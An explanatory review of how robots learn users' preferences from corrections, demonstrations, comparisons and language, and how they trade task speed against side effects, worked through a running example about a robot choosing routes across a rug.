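People can also show a robot the whole task or rank its attempts. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Mehta and Losey, 2022) describes how to combine these with corrections when the robot knows the relevant features. The robot multiplies its starting probability for each weight vector by the probability of each piece of feedback under those weights. This assumes that, once the weights are known, one piece of feedback does not make another more or less likely.

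Each kind of feedback narrows the range of λ differently. If a user who never errs corrects the robot from route A to route B, the correction gives only a lower limit of 4/3. If the user instead guides the robot along B from the start, with all three routes in mind, this gives both that lower limit and an upper limit of 6. If the user then says that C is better than A, the range shrinks to between 2.5 and 6.

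Mehta and Losey's own method does not need a list of features. It trains several neural networks to score the person's demonstrations and corrections higher than slightly altered versions of them, and to agree with the person's rankings. In their experiments, it learned new or unexpected tasks more accurately than methods with fixed features. However, these networks contain no explicit λ that a user could inspect or adjust.

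### Adding words, timing and changes to the scene

A push often changes several features at once, and a few words can make clear which one the user meant. In *QuickLAP* (Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues, 2025), a language model reads what the user said during the correction. It picks out the relevant features and suggests a change m in each weight, along with its confidence, which the method converts into a variance v. The update for each weight becomes

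change = (v × feature difference + m) / (v/η + 1).

When the language model's estimate is very uncertain, v is large and the formula reduces to the original rule. Suppose the user pushes the robot from A to B and says "keep off the rug", and the language model outputs an increase in λ of 2 with a variance of 0.1. With η still at 0.2, λ rises by (0.3 + 2) / 1.5 = 1.53, and the robot switches to B after one correction.

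In a simulated drive past a traffic cone and a puddle, the error in the learned weights was 0.08 with pushes and words, compared with 0.59 with pushes alone. In simulation, words alone did about as well as both together, although the language model still had access to which features the push had changed. With 15 non-expert drivers, combining the two gave a significantly lower error than using either alone, partly because people said things like "move to the right lane", which don't correspond to any one feature. The researchers had again shown participants the behaviour to teach. It is also unclear how much of the exchange rate comes from the user, since "Keep off the rug" doesn't specify a number of minutes and the size of m is largely the language model's estimate.

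The timing of a correction is informative too. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026) used 876 corrections from 120 people to learn how people value a robot's behaviour from moment to moment. It compared the corrected motion with the original motion, as the basic rule does. It also compared moments before the correction, assuming that the user's opinion of the robot was falling, either throughout or after an early peak. Comparing motions was better for inferring the user's goal, and comparing moments did well at predicting when people would intervene. Using both worked well for both purposes, including for people whose corrections were not in the training data. The method learns a general value function, so it too leaves λ implicit.

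Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026), in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, let the user rearrange the scene while the robot repeats the same motion. If the user moves only a laptop, for example, the laptop must be what mattered. In one test with a cup beside the laptop, none of their models could identify which object to avoid from corrections to the robot's motion, but one could when the laptop had been moved. The researchers produced all the corrections themselves and have not yet tested the method with users.

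Ngui and colleagues also suggest that a user could stop editing as soon as the robot's behaviour becomes acceptable, which could reveal how much a preference is worth. In the rug example, the user might slide the rug aside until route A is exactly as good as route B. If A then leaves 2⅓ stains on average, 10 + 2⅓λ = 14 + λ, so λ is exactly 3. An ordinary correction gives only a lower or upper limit on λ. They leave recovering weights from such edits to future work.

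## What if a correction is clumsy or concerns something the agent does not measure?

The basic rule treats every difference between the original and the corrected behaviour as intended. This is wrong when a push changes more than the user meant it to. It is also wrong when the user is protecting something the agent has no feature for, because the rule can only change the weights of features the agent already has.

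### Unintended learning

Suppose a robot arm carries a cup too high and the user pushes it down. An arm with many joints is awkward to steer, so the push also brings the cup closer to the user's body. The robot correctly raises the weight on staying near the table, but it also infers that the user wants the cup close to them. Losey and colleagues call this *unintended learning*, which the user has to make more corrections to undo.

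Their remedy is to update one weight per correction. The robot chooses the weight as follows:

1. For each weight, it considers how the features of its best path would shift if that weight changed slightly. A user who wanted to change only that weight would push in the direction of this shift.
2. It picks the weight whose shift best matches the observed change in features.
3. It updates that weight and leaves the others alone.

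Calculating the shifts takes too long while the arm is moving, so Losey and colleagues assume that each weight mainly affects its own feature. The robot then updates only the weight of the feature that changed most. Suppose a push raises closeness to the table by 0.5 and lowers distance from the user by 0.2, both on a scale from 0 to 1. With a step size of 0.2, the basic rule changes the two weights by 0.1 and −0.04, while the one-feature rule makes only the first change.

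Which feature changed most depends on the units. In the rug example, a correction from route A to route B adds four minutes and removes three stains. Four is larger than three, so the rule would lower the weight on time and leave the weight on stains unchanged. Losey and colleagues avoid this by scaling the features to be equally sensitive, and in their simulations they keep the weight on path length fixed.

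The rule fails when the user means to correct two things at once. If one push lowers the cup and also turns it upright, the robot learns only from the larger change, and the user has to push again to correct the other. If every push changed the cup's height more than its angle, the robot would never learn about the angle.

Losey and colleagues first compared the rules in a simulation where the robot should have carried a cup lower and ignored its distance from the user. The two rules performed identically when the simulated user pushed perfectly. When the user pushed imprecisely and tended to pull the cup towards their own body, the user had to correct the robot at an average of 5.24 timesteps with the basic rule and 3.56 with the one-feature rule.

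Twelve people then tried both rules on a real arm. In one task the arm carried the cup too high, and in the other it also held the cup at the wrong angle. The researchers explained how each rule worked but did not tell participants to correct one thing at a time.

When two weights were wrong, the one-feature rule produced final weights significantly closer to the correct ones. Participants could fix height and angle with separate pushes, so the rule's assumption did little harm. When only one weight was wrong, the rule better preserved the angle weight, which had been correct from the start, but it learned the height weight significantly less well. In both tasks, it made fewer updates in the wrong direction, and participants reported less need to undo what the robot had learned.

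The gain was in what the robot had learned by the end. The rules did not differ significantly in the overall regret of the paths the arm took, or in how hard or how long people pushed.

### How people correct good and bad robots

Even a precise correction is hard to interpret without knowing what makes people intervene. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether this depends on how competent the robot is and how it moves. Sixty people each supervised an arm for 64 attempts to put coloured shapes into matching holes. The arm's planned motion would succeed 25% of the time for half the participants and 75% for the other half. The researchers also varied how the arm moved. It either took the shortest path, exaggerated its path to make the target obvious early (a *legible* motion), or started towards the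 wrong target.

Participants believed that the robot was learning from them and that they would earn more if it succeeded. In fact, the robot followed a script, and everyone received the full payment.

| | Robot that succeeds 25% of the time | Robot that succeeds 75% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes that people failed to correct | 11% | 3% |
| Correct motions that people corrected anyway | 2% | 10% |
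| Path remaining at the correction, shortest-path motion | 5% | 14% |
| Path remaining at the correction, legible motion | 4% | 16% |

The researchers had expected people to trust the better robot and give it more leeway, but the opposite happened. They suggest that people hold a competent robot to a higher standard and are more forgiving of an incompetent one. Legibility had no significant effect on how often people missed mistakes or made unnecessary corrections.

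These results are a problem for any method that assumes the user's tolerance is fixed. As a robot improves, its user may start to intervene sooner, and the robot could mistake this for a rise in λ. Silence is also weaker evidence of approval when the robot often fails, as it probably will early on, when its estimate of λ is still poor.

The study also tested the assumption that people trade effort against precision. More forceful corrections were more precise, as the assumption implies, but the link was weak. For the less competent robot, the link was significantly weaker with legible motions than with shortest-path ones.

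Each combination of conditions had only ten people. The timing analysis also treated about 1,950 corrections as independent, although each person made many of them, so it probably overstates how certain the differences are. Every attempt also had one right answer, but people can reasonably disagree about how to weigh stains against minutes.

### What the timing of a correction reveals

If people intervene when a robot's behaviour starts to look wrong, the timing of their corrections is evidence about what they want. Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, studied 3,585 corrections by 120 people in the same shape-placing task. They trained a neural network to predict, from the arm's motion, whether and when someone would intervene. A network given seven features of the motion predicted this better than one given only the efficiency of the path,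 which noisy-choice models commonly use to explain corrections in such tasks.

The researchers then tried to infer which position the person had in mind. They made one estimate from where the person grasped the arm and which way they first pushed it, and another from the timing. Combining the two worked better than using either alone for corrections in the first 90% of the motion. When the researchers included later corrections, adding the timing made the estimate worse. Many people waited until the arm had almost arrived, and by then where they grasped it was already a good guide to the target.

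Timing also added nothing once the robot knew where the person had let go, because people usually let go very close to the target. Timing is therefore most useful for responding before a correction is complete.

Wang and Fitzgerald's later study, which compared moments before a correction, found that the order of events also matters. Their best model predicted the time left until a correction with an average error of about one second. When they shuffled the values the models had assigned to recent moments, predictions became significantly worse for five of the six models. This suggests that people respond to a trend in the robot's behaviour as well as to its current state.

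Neither study used timing to control a robot or to estimate λ. Timing could in principle also help estimate λ, because a user who watches the robot make one stain and steps in before it makes a second reveals more than a user who corrects the whole route afterwards.

### When the reason is not among the features

Suppose a child is asleep beside route A, and the robot measures only minutes and stains. The user doesn't mind stains but pushes the robot onto route B to keep it away from the child. With a step size of 0.2, three corrections again raise λ to 1.8, and the robot takes route B on its own.

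The robot now appears to have learned the right lesson, but it will still make mistakes in other settings. Suppose it must choose between a 10-minute route with two stains and a 13-minute route with none, in a room with no child. At λ = 1.8, the two stains count as 3.6 extra minutes, which brings the first route to 13.6, so the robot takes the second and wastes three minutes. In another house, it may drive past a sleeping child because the floor there is clean. An agent may sacrifice a missing feature more as it optimizes harder for the features it has.

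Tracking uncertainty about λ does not solve this. The probabilities of all possible values must add up to 1, so when every value explains the correction badly, the least bad one can still get a high probability.

Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, propose that the robot also estimate β, which represents how consistently the user chooses, instead of fixing it in advance. The estimate is high if some set of weights makes the user's behaviour look sensible. It is low if the behaviour looks random under every set, probably because the user cares about something the robot doesn't measure.

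The rug example shows how this works. Suppose the child is asleep beside route B, and the user pushes the robot from B to a route D that takes 15 minutes and leaves 2 stains. D is both slower and dirtier than B, so no positive λ can justify the change. The noisy-choice model gives it a probability of

P(user prefers D to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(β × (1 + λ))).

This probability is 12% if β is 0.5 and λ is 3, and 38% if β is 0.5 and λ is 0. It reaches its maximum, 50%, only when β is 0. After five such corrections, random behaviour is about four times as likely an explanation as a user with β = 0.5 and λ = 0, and the ratio is much larger when λ is higher. The basic rule would instead lower λ by 0.2 after each correction, as if the user had wanted an extra stain.

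Estimating β requires a fixed scale for the weights, because doubling every weight and halving β leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Bobu and colleagues therefore consider only weight vectors of length 1.

### Detecting a missing feature during a push

Considering every combination of weights and β is too slow while an arm is moving, so Bobu and colleagues use a shortcut for physical corrections. The robot calculates the weakest push that would have changed the measured features as much as the actual push did. It then estimates

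β = k / (2κ × (actual effort − least effort)),

where k is the number of dimensions of the push, κ is the price of effort, and effort is the squared strength of a push.

Suppose k is 7, κ is 1, and the robot measures only the cup's height. A user who wants the cup lower pushes almost straight down, with an effort of 10 when 9 would have been enough, so β is 3.5. A user who wants the cup upright twists it, which happens to lower it slightly. If that effort is also 10, but 3 would have lowered the cup just as much, β is 0.5.

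To decide what counts as low, the researchers told people what to correct and recorded their corrections, so they knew which ones the robot's features could explain. The robot can use these corrections to calculate the probability p that its features explain a new one. It multiplies the step size by p, so p = 1 gives the basic rule and p = 0 leaves the weights unchanged. With a step size of 0.2, a correction that removes three stains raises λ by 0.6 if p is 1, but only by 0.06 if p is 0.1. People often change several features by accident, so the researchers estimate β separately for each feature, which also helps with clumsy pushes.

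In one demonstration, a robot arm that measured only its distance from the table received corrections meant to keep a cup upright. The version with a fixed β learned a false weight for that distance and its path oscillated, while the version that estimated β largely ignored the corrections and moved smoothly. When the user did want the cup closer to the table, both versions learned the correct weight.

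Bobu and colleagues also tested the full calculation on demonstrations, in which a person guides the arm through the whole task. Twelve people moved a cup while avoiding a laptop, and the robot measured path length, height above the table and distance from the laptop. The robot gave a high probability to the correct weights, with a high β. The researchers also simulated a perfect demonstration of keeping the cup away from a person, a distance the robot did not measure. In that case, the robot gave roughly equal probability to all weights and favoured the lowest values of β.

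A robot with a low estimate of β can ignore the correction, or it can stop and ask for clarification. Ignoring the correction keeps the robot from learning the wrong thing, but in the demonstration it also meant that the cup stayed tilted however often the user tried to straighten it.

The method also can't detect every missing feature. When the child is asleep beside route A, a high λ explains the user's correction well, so β stays high and the robot wrongly adopts that λ. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge this problem and expect it to be worse for robots with more features, because they can find some explanation for almost any single correction. More varied feedback solves the problem, since a false explanation will eventually fail to fit it. For example, if the same user lets the robot dirty the rug when the child is elsewhere, a high λ no longer fits.

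### Teaching the robot a new feature

Once a robot has detected that it is missing a feature, the user can teach it that feature directly. In 2021 Andreea Bobu and three co-authors introduced a way to do this called Feature Expansive Reward Learning (FERL), which Ngui and colleagues describe and extend. In FERL, the user gives a few *feature traces*, moving the robot from a place where the feature is strong to one where it is weak. For example, to teach a robot to avoid a laptop, the user starts with the arm above the laptop and moves it away.

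A neural network then learns to assign each situation a value. Training pushes the values to fall steadily along each trace, with all traces starting at about the same value and ending at about the same lower value. Because the traces concern only one feature, the network needs much less data than it would to learn a whole task.

A trace defines the feature but not its weight. If the user drives the rug robot from beside the sleeping child to the far end of the hall, the robot can learn to measure closeness to the child. It still needs further corrections or comparisons to learn how many extra minutes the user would accept to keep it away from the child.

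### Moving the object instead of the robot

Traces can be ambiguous in the same way as pushes, and the scene edits that Ngui and colleagues propose can help with both.

Their system, FERRET, can learn from both kinds of trace. One version describes each object by its position relative to the robot's hand, its type, and properties such as whether it is open, fragile or hot. Moving the laptop to the left then has the same effect on the description as moving the hand to the right. Two other versions represent the scene as a network of objects, so they can also learn preferences that no movement of the arm alone could express, such as preferences about an open cup standing near a laptop.

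The researchers compared these versions with FERL in three simulated tests, repeating each with five random starting points. When the task was simply to avoid a laptop, all the models learned the feature from traces of the robot's motion. From scene edits, only the version with relative positions learned it accurately. FERL's inputs didn't contain enough information about the scene, and the two network versions treated too wide an area as dangerous. The version with relative positions was also the only one that could tell the laptop from a cup beside it.

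In the third test, the robot had to avoid the laptop only when carrying an open cup. The researchers added traces with a closed cup to show that position didn't matter in that case. FERL learned the same feature for both cups because its inputs did not include whether a cup was open. The two network versions did best, with almost no error for the closed cup.

Many physical scenes are hard to edit, since a user can slide a laptop aside but can't easily move a wall. Ngui and colleagues therefore collect traces in extended reality, where the user can move virtual objects or swap a full cup for an empty one, and the robot can't damage anything.

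### Asking about what the demonstrations left unclear

Sometimes the robot does measure the right feature but can't tell whether the user cares about it. Suppose a user demonstrates the rug task three times, taking about 14 minutes each time. The first run leaves no stains, the second leaves three, and the third leaves one. The user may not mind stains, or may have been concentrating on keeping the box upright. Standard methods assume the user doesn't mind stains and learn a low λ.

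*Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes this problem with a separate β for each feature. The probability of a demonstration then depends on each weight multiplied by its own β. If the β for stains is zero, every value of λ predicts the same demonstrations, so more demonstrations won't help the agent estimate λ unless the user starts to pay attention to stains.

Their method looks for features that vary a lot between demonstrations. It compares this variation with simulations in which a demonstrator did or didn't try to control the feature, because a spread that is large for one feature may be normal for another. A language model first removes features that most people would consider irrelevant to the task. The robot then says, for example, that it is uncertain how to handle the distance to the laptop, and asks for new demonstrations that take this distance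 into account. When it combines the two sets, it assumes a high β for the named feature in the new demonstrations and a low β in the old ones.

In simulation, the demonstrator gave ten demonstrations that neglected one or two of four features, then up to five new demonstrations. Asking about the features the method identified led to better rewards than asking about random features. The advantage varied in size and was smaller when the neglected feature had turned out well by accident.

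The researchers then tested the request for new demonstrations with twelve people and a real robot arm. Each person gave demonstrations under three conditions: with no guidance, after watching the robot perform the task, and after the robot named the feature it was unsure about. The researchers measured how much the new demonstrations improved the robot's choice of motions, as a fraction of the range between the worst and best available motions.

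| Guidance before the new demonstrations | Change in reward | Workload (0–100) | Preferred by |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.018 | 28.1 | 2 people |
| Watching the robot | −0.016 | 28.3 | 5 people |
| Naming the feature | **+0.021** | 25.6 | 5 people |

Only naming the feature improved the reward, and the difference from the other two conditions was statistically significant. Workload and preference did not differ significantly. Some participants liked having specific directions, while others found it easier to fix a motion they had just seen.

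The improvement depended on how the robot weighted the demonstrations. When it treated old and new ones alike, naming the feature changed the reward by −0.017, about the same as in the other conditions. When the researchers applied the special weighting to all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant. Much of the measured benefit therefore came from the robot having a specific feature to look for in the new demonstrations. The explanation did also change what people did. Most reported emphasizing the feature the robot had named, whereas after watching the robot they often misidentified the problem.

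The researchers also made sure the robot always named the right feature, and they told participants beforehand that all four features mattered. The study therefore did not test whether the robot can find a neglected feature in real people's demonstrations or distinguish a user who forgot about stains from one who doesn't mind them.

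## How does an agent learn which effects the user minds?

The update rules for corrections start from features that measure a side effect, such as the number of stains. But a new robot may detect that it is on a rug without knowing that anyone minds. *A Multi-Objective Approach to Mitigate Negative Side Effects* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2020) is about an agent in this situation, which knows its task well but has to learn after deployment which of its actions have side effects.

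The method, which Saisubramanian and colleagues extended in 2022, has three steps:

1. The agent collects feedback about its actions, from people or from its own exploration.
2. It trains a model to predict the side-effect penalty for each action in each situation, including situations that nobody has commented on. The researchers use a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees.
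3. It plans again, making the total predicted penalty as small as possible while giving up no more than the slack δ in task reward.

The penalty stays separate from the task reward, so mistaken feedback about side effects can't damage what the agent knows about its task.

### Task first, side effects second

Without slack, the agent would consider side effects only when choosing between equally fast plans, and often only one plan is fastest. Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib (2015) introduced the form of slack that the method uses in *Multi-Objective MDPs with Conditional Lexicographic Reward Preferences*. Their example is a car that can drive itself on some roads but not others. An alert driver may want the quickest route but accept a small delay to do less of the driving. For a tired driver, the car puts self-driving roads first and allows no slack.

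The planner applies slack by restricting which actions the agent may use. Let Q(s, a) be the task reward the agent expects if it takes action a in situation s and then does the task as well as it can. When it plans to reduce side effects, it may take action a only if

best Q in s − Q(s, a) ≤ (1 − γ) × δ.

Here γ is the *discount factor*, a number below 1 by which the agent multiplies a reward for each step of delay. If every action loses the full allowance, the total loss is (1 − γ)δ × (1 + γ + γ² + …). The sum in brackets equals 1/(1 − γ), so the total is δ. With γ at 0.95 and a slack of 4 minutes, each action can lose up to 0.2 minutes.

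This restriction keeps the total loss within δ, but it can rule out good plans. Suppose routes A and B separate at a single junction and each step takes a minute. With γ at 0.95, choosing B loses about 2.2 discounted minutes. That is well within a slack of 4, but the robot has to take A because B's whole loss comes from one decision and exceeds what the restriction allows there. Miura, Wray and Zilberstein (2022), in *Heuristic Search for SSPs with Lexicographic Preferences over Multiple Costs*, note that plans found this way can be arbitrarily worse than the best one. They instead apply the slack to the whole plan, so the agent picks the plan with the fewest side effects from all those whose expected task reward is within δ of the best.

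### Three values of slack

In the rug example, the fastest route takes 10 minutes. If slack is defined over the whole plan and there is no discounting, the robot may use any route that takes up to 10 + δ minutes, and it chooses the one with the fewest stains.

| Slack δ | Routes allowed | Route taken | Regret if λ = 1 | Regret if λ = 3 | Regret if λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | A | A | 0 | 5 | 22 |
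| 4 | A, B | B | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 10 | A, B, C | C | 6 | 3 | 0 |

A slack of 4 is right for the user with λ = 3 only because of the routes available. If B took 15 minutes, this user would still prefer it, because its cost would be 18, compared with 22 for A and 20 for C. But a robot with a slack of 4 would go back to A.

Miura and colleagues also show that an agent can do better by choosing at random. With a slack of 3, the robot could take B three times in four and A otherwise. Its trips would average 13 minutes, which is within the slack, and 1.75 stains instead of 4. Most trips would take 14 minutes, however, so the limit holds only on average.

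*Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) gives versions of task-first planning for agents that learn by trial and error. In one version, the agent allows each action a small tolerance τ, and its total loss of task reward is eventually at most τ/(1 − γ), the same relation as above. Another version multiplies the task reward by a factor that rises whenever the agent falls too far behind on the task. For the robot with a slack of 3 and random choices, this multiplier would settle at three quarters of a stain per minute, equivalent to λ = 4/3. Slack therefore implies an exchange rate, but the rate depends on which routes exist.

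### Estimating the slack

Saisubramanian and colleagues offer a way to calculate δ once the agent has learned which actions have side effects:

1. The agent finds the best task reward it can get if it ignores side effects.
2. It removes every action that causes a side effect and finds the best task reward again.
3. It sets δ to the difference. If it can't complete the task without the removed actions, δ is infinite and the user has to choose a value.

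This is provably the smallest slack that avoids side effects altogether. In the rug example, the best times are 10 minutes with stains and 20 without, so δ is 10 and the robot takes route C.

The calculation gives every user the same answer because it ignores how many stains the robot avoids and how much the user minds them. If the only clean route took an hour, δ would be 50 minutes, and the robot would take the extra 50 minutes to protect the rug. The user can override a slack that seems too high, but then the user has to decide how much delay is worth accepting to avoid stains.

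The researchers raise the related problem that the planner uses all the slack it has, even if the last part achieves very little. In their example, a slack of 25% of the best task reward leaves an expected penalty of 3, and doubling the slack removes the penalty. Many users would not want that trade. In the rug example, raising δ from 4 to 10 makes the robot spend six more minutes to avoid one stain, which is a loss for anyone with λ below 6.

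One suggestion is to show the user several plans with different amounts of slack and let the user pick one. The choice would also provide evidence about λ, as a demonstration does.

### Types of feedback and their biases

Saisubramanian and colleagues compare several types of human feedback. Only one includes the size of the penalty. For the others, the agent records zero for an acceptable action and a fixed penalty k for an unacceptable one. In the experiments, k is the largest penalty in the problem.

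| Feedback | What the user does | What the agent records | Bias or weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact penalty | Gives a number for a randomly chosen action | That number | People can rarely give accurate numbers |
| Strict approval | Rejects any action with a side effect | k if rejected, 0 if approved | Mild and severe effects look the same |
| Lenient approval | Rejects only actions with severe side effects | k if rejected, 0 if approved | Mild effects look harmless |
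| Correction | Stops the agent and chooses another action | 0 for the chosen action, k for all others in that situation | Harmless alternatives look harmful |
| Demonstration mismatch | Performs the whole task | k where the agent's plan differs, 0 where it matches | Harmless differences look harmful |

People giving approval may also find it hard to judge one action without seeing the rest of the plan. Corrections avoid this problem, but someone has to watch the robot all the time. If that person looks away, the agent records whatever it does as acceptable. Wang, Wang and colleagues found that people also miss some of an unreliable robot's mistakes. Each missed mistake is then wrongly labeled as acceptable.

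The types of feedback also differ in which situations they cover. Exact penalties and approvals concern randomly chosen situations, so they cover most of the environment. Corrections cover only places the agent visits, and demonstrations cover only places the user visits. An agent can also explore by itself in a simulator that supplies the penalties. It then learns mainly about the area around its usual route, which is often enough because it rarely needs to go anywhere else.

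### Tests in box-pushing and driving

The researchers tested the method in two simulations, each with five versions of a 15-by-15 grid. In the first, a robot pushes a box to a goal as quickly as possible. Some surfaces suffer mild damage, with a penalty of 5, and others severe damage, with a penalty of 10. In the second, a car can cross each square slowly at a cost of 2 or quickly at a cost of 1. Driving quickly through a puddle has a penalty of 5, or 10 if pedestrians are nearby. The researchers simulated the feedback and averaged the results over 100 trials.

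They first used problems in which the agent could avoid all side effects, and calculated δ as described above. Corrections needed the least feedback, since each one pointed the agent to an acceptable action. Exact penalties and strict approval greatly reduced side effects after 500 queries. Lenient approval did less well because the agent never learned about mild effects. Even many demonstrations did not always help much, but they were better than no feedback. The exploration strategies worked about equally well, whether the agent tried a random action 10%, 50% or 90% of the time.

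The comparison also included an agent whose objective was a weighted sum of task reward and a learned penalty. The researchers tried weights from 0.1 to 0.9 and used 0.8, which had given the best trade-off in training. This agent did poorly however much feedback it received, but with a perfect model of side effects it sometimes did about as well as an agent that knew all the penalties from the start. The weighted sum may therefore be more sensitive to errors in the learned model. However, the researchers had to adapt the method to their setting and tried only weights below 1, so the result is weak evidence against weighted sums in general.

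They then removed every harmless path from the box-pushing problems. The slack calculation then has no finite answer, so they set δ to 15% of the expected task cost, since the calculated values had usually been within that range. Strict approval now did worse, because an agent that must cause some damage needs to know which damage is mild. Demonstrations did about as well as the other types. The researchers didn't run this test for driving, because the car can always avoid splashing people by slowing down.

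Finally, they reduced the slack to as little as 40% of the calculated value in problems where side effects were avoidable. Side effects tended to increase as the slack shrank, while the cost of the task changed only slightly. Avoiding side effects therefore added little to that cost, so these problems were not a hard test of how to trade side effects against the task.

### What a correction teaches the agent

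Under the noisy-choice model, a correction from route A to route B is evidence that λ exceeds 4/3. Here, the same correction gives the first step towards B a penalty of zero and the first steps towards A and C a penalty of k, so the agent learns where the user objected but not how much time the user would give up.

This matters when conditions change. Suppose B is closed the next day and δ is 10. A and C have the same recorded penalty. The planner breaks ties in favour of the task, so the robot takes A and leaves four stains, even though a user with λ = 3 would have preferred C.

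The size of k makes no difference. If every penalty were ten times larger, the same plan would still have the lowest total, so a slightly annoyed user and a furious one would get the same route. Exact penalties contain more information. From penalties of 5 and 10, the car can learn that splashing a pedestrian is as bad as two other splashes. But this comparison between side effects doesn't tell the car how much extra time to spend avoiding either one.

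Only δ determines how much worse the agent may do at the task to avoid side effects, and the agent doesn't learn δ from corrections. With a slack of 3, the robot will keep choosing A however often the user moves it to B, because B takes too long. In one of their later experiments, Saisubramanian and colleagues explicitly had the agent ignore feedback if following it would exceed the slack. Yet each correction from A to B shows that this user would accept four more minutes to avoid three stains, which is a reason to raise δ.

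Because the task comes first, Saisubramanian and colleagues call the method unsuitable for safety-critical side effects.

### When feedback is not enough

An agent can't learn where side effects occur if it doesn't perceive what causes them. In another test, the researchers hid the floor surface from the box-pushing robot, so it could observe only whether it was pushing the box. The same action was acceptable on bare floor but not on a rug, so the feedback seemed contradictory and the agent learned much less.

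One way is to let the user change which features the agent represents. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) describes a robot that revises its features when a user explains in words what is wrong with its motion. In a study with 12 people, the robot had learned the intended reward by the end of a series of corrections and kept performing well afterwards. Other methods got worse as they accumulated irrelevant features. The participants saw the intended motion beside the robot's own, so they didn't have to decide what they wanted.

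The user can also change the room. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein call this *environment shaping*, and score each change as

value = reduction in side-effect penalty − cost of the change.

In a box-pushing simulation, a simulated user could choose from 24 changes to the environment, such as covering the rug with a protective sheet or moving a vase into a corner. After watching at most five runs, the user could find a change that prevented the side effects without altering the robot's route, even when the robot could not have avoided them itself.

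The value of such a change depends on λ. If a sheet keeps route A free of stains, the route's total cost falls to 10 minutes. The sheet then saves the equivalent of 4 minutes per trip for a user with λ = 1, 7 minutes for λ = 3, and 10 minutes for λ = 8. The effort or money a user will spend on a sheet is therefore evidence about λ, and the agent could use that evidence in rooms without a sheet.

### Choosing which feedback to request

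Since each type of feedback has its own bias, an agent may do better with a mixture. Anand and Saisubramanian (2024), in *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback*, let the agent decide what to ask about and what type of answer to request:

1. The agent groups similar situations together, such as those with a vase on a carpet and those with a vase on a hard floor.
2. It asks most about the groups in which recent feedback differed most from its predictions.
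3. It chooses a type of feedback by considering how informative that type has been, how likely the user is to respond, and how much effort a response takes. Types it has rarely used get a bonus.
4. It updates its model of side effects and repeats the process until it has used up its budget for questions.

The agent can choose from seven types of feedback. The user can approve or correct an action, with or without a severity rating, or give a demonstration. The agent can also ask the user which of two actions is safer, or track where the user looks.

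In four simulations, this method led to side-effect penalties similar to or lower than those of the alternatives. When the agent used only one type of feedback, corrections needed the least data. Combining two types generally helped, but the best order varied. Demonstrations were more useful before corrections in a box-pushing task, and after them in a room full of vases. The main argument for letting the agent choose is that a designer would rarely know the best order in advance.

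Anand and Saisubramanian use a weighted sum instead of slack, so their agent has an explicit exchange rate between the task and side effects. They set it by hand, giving the task and the penalty a weight of 1 each. A mild side effect has a penalty of 5 and a severe one 10, so breaking a vase on a hard floor counts the same as ten extra moves.

The method raised the task cost substantially in some cases. In a room with vases, the average task cost was 63.0, compared with 36.0 for an agent that ignored side effects and 54.5 for one that knew the true penalties. In a simulated city, the figures were 49.2, 36.1 and 51.4. Whether the 75% increase over the agent that ignored side effects is worthwhile in the room depends on how much the user cares about the vases, which the agent never learns. The simulated users answered immediately and correctly, and the agent knew in advance how likely they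 were to answer and how much effort answering would take. The researchers have not yet tested the method with people.

Who starts the exchange also seems to matter. *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compared feedback that a system requested with feedback that people volunteered while working near robots. Requests produced more responses (an average of 9.2, compared with 5.2) without clearly increasing mental effort, but volunteered feedback was a much better guide to how safe people felt. Approval queries may therefore collect more data than corrections but reveal less about what bothers the user.

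The wording of a request can also distort the answers. In the study by Merker and colleagues, people heard that the robot was uncertain about its distance to the laptop. Some demonstrated a comfortable working distance and ended up closer to the laptop than before, while others took it as a request to stay as far away as possible. People also became less careful about the features the robot had not mentioned. An agent that names one side effect may therefore get a clear but exaggerated answer about it, and worse information about the others.

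### A survey of users' attitudes

Task-first planning with slack is useful only if people mind minor side effects and will accept slower work to reduce them. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein's survey examined these assumptions and also found wide differences in tolerance. They recruited 500 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks, and checked their English and their familiarity with AI. They then invited 300 of them, all over 30, to take part, because earlier research had found older participants less likely to game such surveys. They also discarded incomplete and very fast responses. The results may not apply to younger people or those who know little about AI.

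In both the household survey and the driving survey, about half of respondents said that side effects would not affect their trust in the system. Another 34% of the household group and 43% of the driving group said their trust might suffer if the side effects did not decrease over time. Many people may therefore tolerate side effects at first but expect the system to learn to avoid them.

The survey also covered slack directly. Saisubramanian (2021), in *Challenges and Directions in Avoiding Negative Side Effects*, reports that people were generally willing to accept a limited loss of performance, such as a longer route. They were more willing for the car, perhaps because drivers already take longer routes to avoid bad roads. This supports giving an agent some slack, but it doesn't show how many minutes people would accept.

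In the driving survey, 92.5% of respondents were willing to install a sensor that detects potholes and limits the car's speed, and about 62% of those would pay $50 for it. Those willing to pay would be giving up time as well as money for a smoother ride.

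## Can questions and comparisons find the weight faster?

A robot that waits for corrections learns about λ only when it has done, or is about to do, something the user dislikes. Once its route is good enough, the corrections stop and so does the learning. If the robot instead asks the user to compare two routes before it sets off, nobody has to put up with the worse one. The robot can also choose the pair that will most narrow the range of likely values for λ.

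### Choosing the pair

Suppose the robot knows that λ is between 0 and 10 and considers every value equally likely. The user prefers B to A if λ is above 4/3, which has a probability of 87%, so the robot would probably learn little by asking. The user prefers B to C if λ is below 6, which has a probability of 60%. Asking the user to compare B and C comes closest to an even split.

If the user prefers C, λ is above 6 and the robot takes route C. If the user prefers B, one more question, comparing A and B, determines the route, so the robot needs at most two answers. Starting from zero, the basic correction rule needed three corrections for a user with λ = 3 and 25 for a user with λ = 8.

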